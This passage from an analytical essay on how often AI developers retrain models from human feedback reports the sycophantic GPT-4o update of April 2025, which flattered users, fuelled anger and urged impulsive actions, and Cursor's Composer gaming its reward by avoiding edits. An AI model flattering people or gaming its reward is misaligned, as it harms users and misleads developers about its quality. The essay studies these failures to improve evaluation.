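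Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The number of edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed this and changed the reward. In both cases, collecting more data under the old rules would only have strengthened the unwanted behavior. Jackson and colleagues argue that such problems are easier to catch in live use than in simulation, because real users complain. That is plausible for broken code, which people notice quickly, but less plausible for code that works now and becomes hard to maintain later.

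### Schedules that nobody has compared

| System | New human responses | New versions | Comparison with an older version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant | Weekly models for about five weeks | Roughly weekly | Crowdworkers compared several versions |
| Llama 2 | Weekly | Five RLHF versions | Both versions answered in the next annotation round |
| Meta's characters | Batches 25 to 41 days apart in late 2024 | About every five weeks after launch | Randomised user test for a week |
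| Composer | Continuous | As often as every five hours | Benchmarks for each version, with some user tests |

The table is not evidence that shorter intervals are better, because the systems do different jobs and their developers had very different amounts of data. None of these companies reports running the same system on two schedules. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early experiment, with agents that built towers on request, that completed two rounds of collecting feedback and retraining. It calls for more research on how best to interleave the two steps.

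Companies also choose what to publish. Meta's account of its failed version is unusually frank, but it appears in a paper about a successful project, and Cursor's article promotes a product. A company that updated its model every day for six months and gained nothing would have little reason to report it, and the same bias affects the plant records.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a stronger reason to explain itself because its failure was already public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

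The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of each change.

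Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. An industrial statistician would suspect an interaction between the changes, which one-at-a-time tests miss and a factorial experiment can estimate. But a factorial experiment would have helped only if it measured the right response. OpenAI did test the combined update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A factorial experiment scored on the same reactions would probably have made the update look beneficial too.

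The company's other tests also looked good, but none of those required for release specifically measured sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' impressions.

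By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had tested the model with users before release and could restore the previous version, the two safeguards that make small changes in a plant fairly safe. Restoring the previous version limited how long the problem lasted, but the user test had contributed to the decision to release the model.

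### Why more of the same feedback would not have helped

Suppose an update raises the share of answers that get a thumbs-up from 50% to 53%, but people who thought the new answers over would approve of only 48%. With 10,000 ratings for each version, the measured gain of 3 points has a standard error of about 0.7 points. With a million ratings for each, the standard error falls to 0.07, but the measured change still has the wrong sign. In steepest-ascent terms, the extra data narrows the confidence cone around a direction that lowers people's considered approval.

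The other industrial safeguards fail in the same way. If the reward model correctly predicts the rise in thumbs-up marks, the ratio of actual to predicted gain is close to 1, and the trust-region rule calls for a longer step. The stopping rule lets training continue because the marks are still rising. Collecting marks every hour instead of every month would only produce the wrong policy sooner.

Nie and colleagues found reasons to distrust thumbs-up marks. People rarely give one to a clarifying question, even if it leads to a better answer later. They often give one at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or saying goodnight, so a model trained on these marks learns to favor flattery. After the twelfth version failed, Meta decided not to train directly against predictions of signals like these. It uses the predictions only as additional scores when ranking candidate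 answers for a training set.

Paid judges have biases too. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links. Clicking the links would have exposed the error, but most workers evidently didn't. Anthropic would have collected the same preference five times in its weekly rounds. Lambert similarly says that sycophancy reflects human tendencies that developers often don't think to mention in their instructions to annotators.

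A different kind of measurement could help. A developer could ask people about an answer a week later, have someone check its facts, or write a test for the specific fault. The researchers making a heat-resistant enzyme did something similar when they began to model activity separately from melting temperature.

OpenAI's promised changes were mostly of this kind. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to let some volunteers try models early, and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. That last commitment gives expert testers something like the power of the committee in evolutionary operation.

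Long-term satisfaction is probably closer to what people want on reflection, but it is slow to measure. Over a year, a company that waits four weeks to learn whether people are still satisfied can check about thirteen times, while Cursor could release more than 1,700 versions. A developer could still use quick feedback for small updates and use the slower measure to compare the current version with a much older one. None of the companies described here has published a test of this approach.
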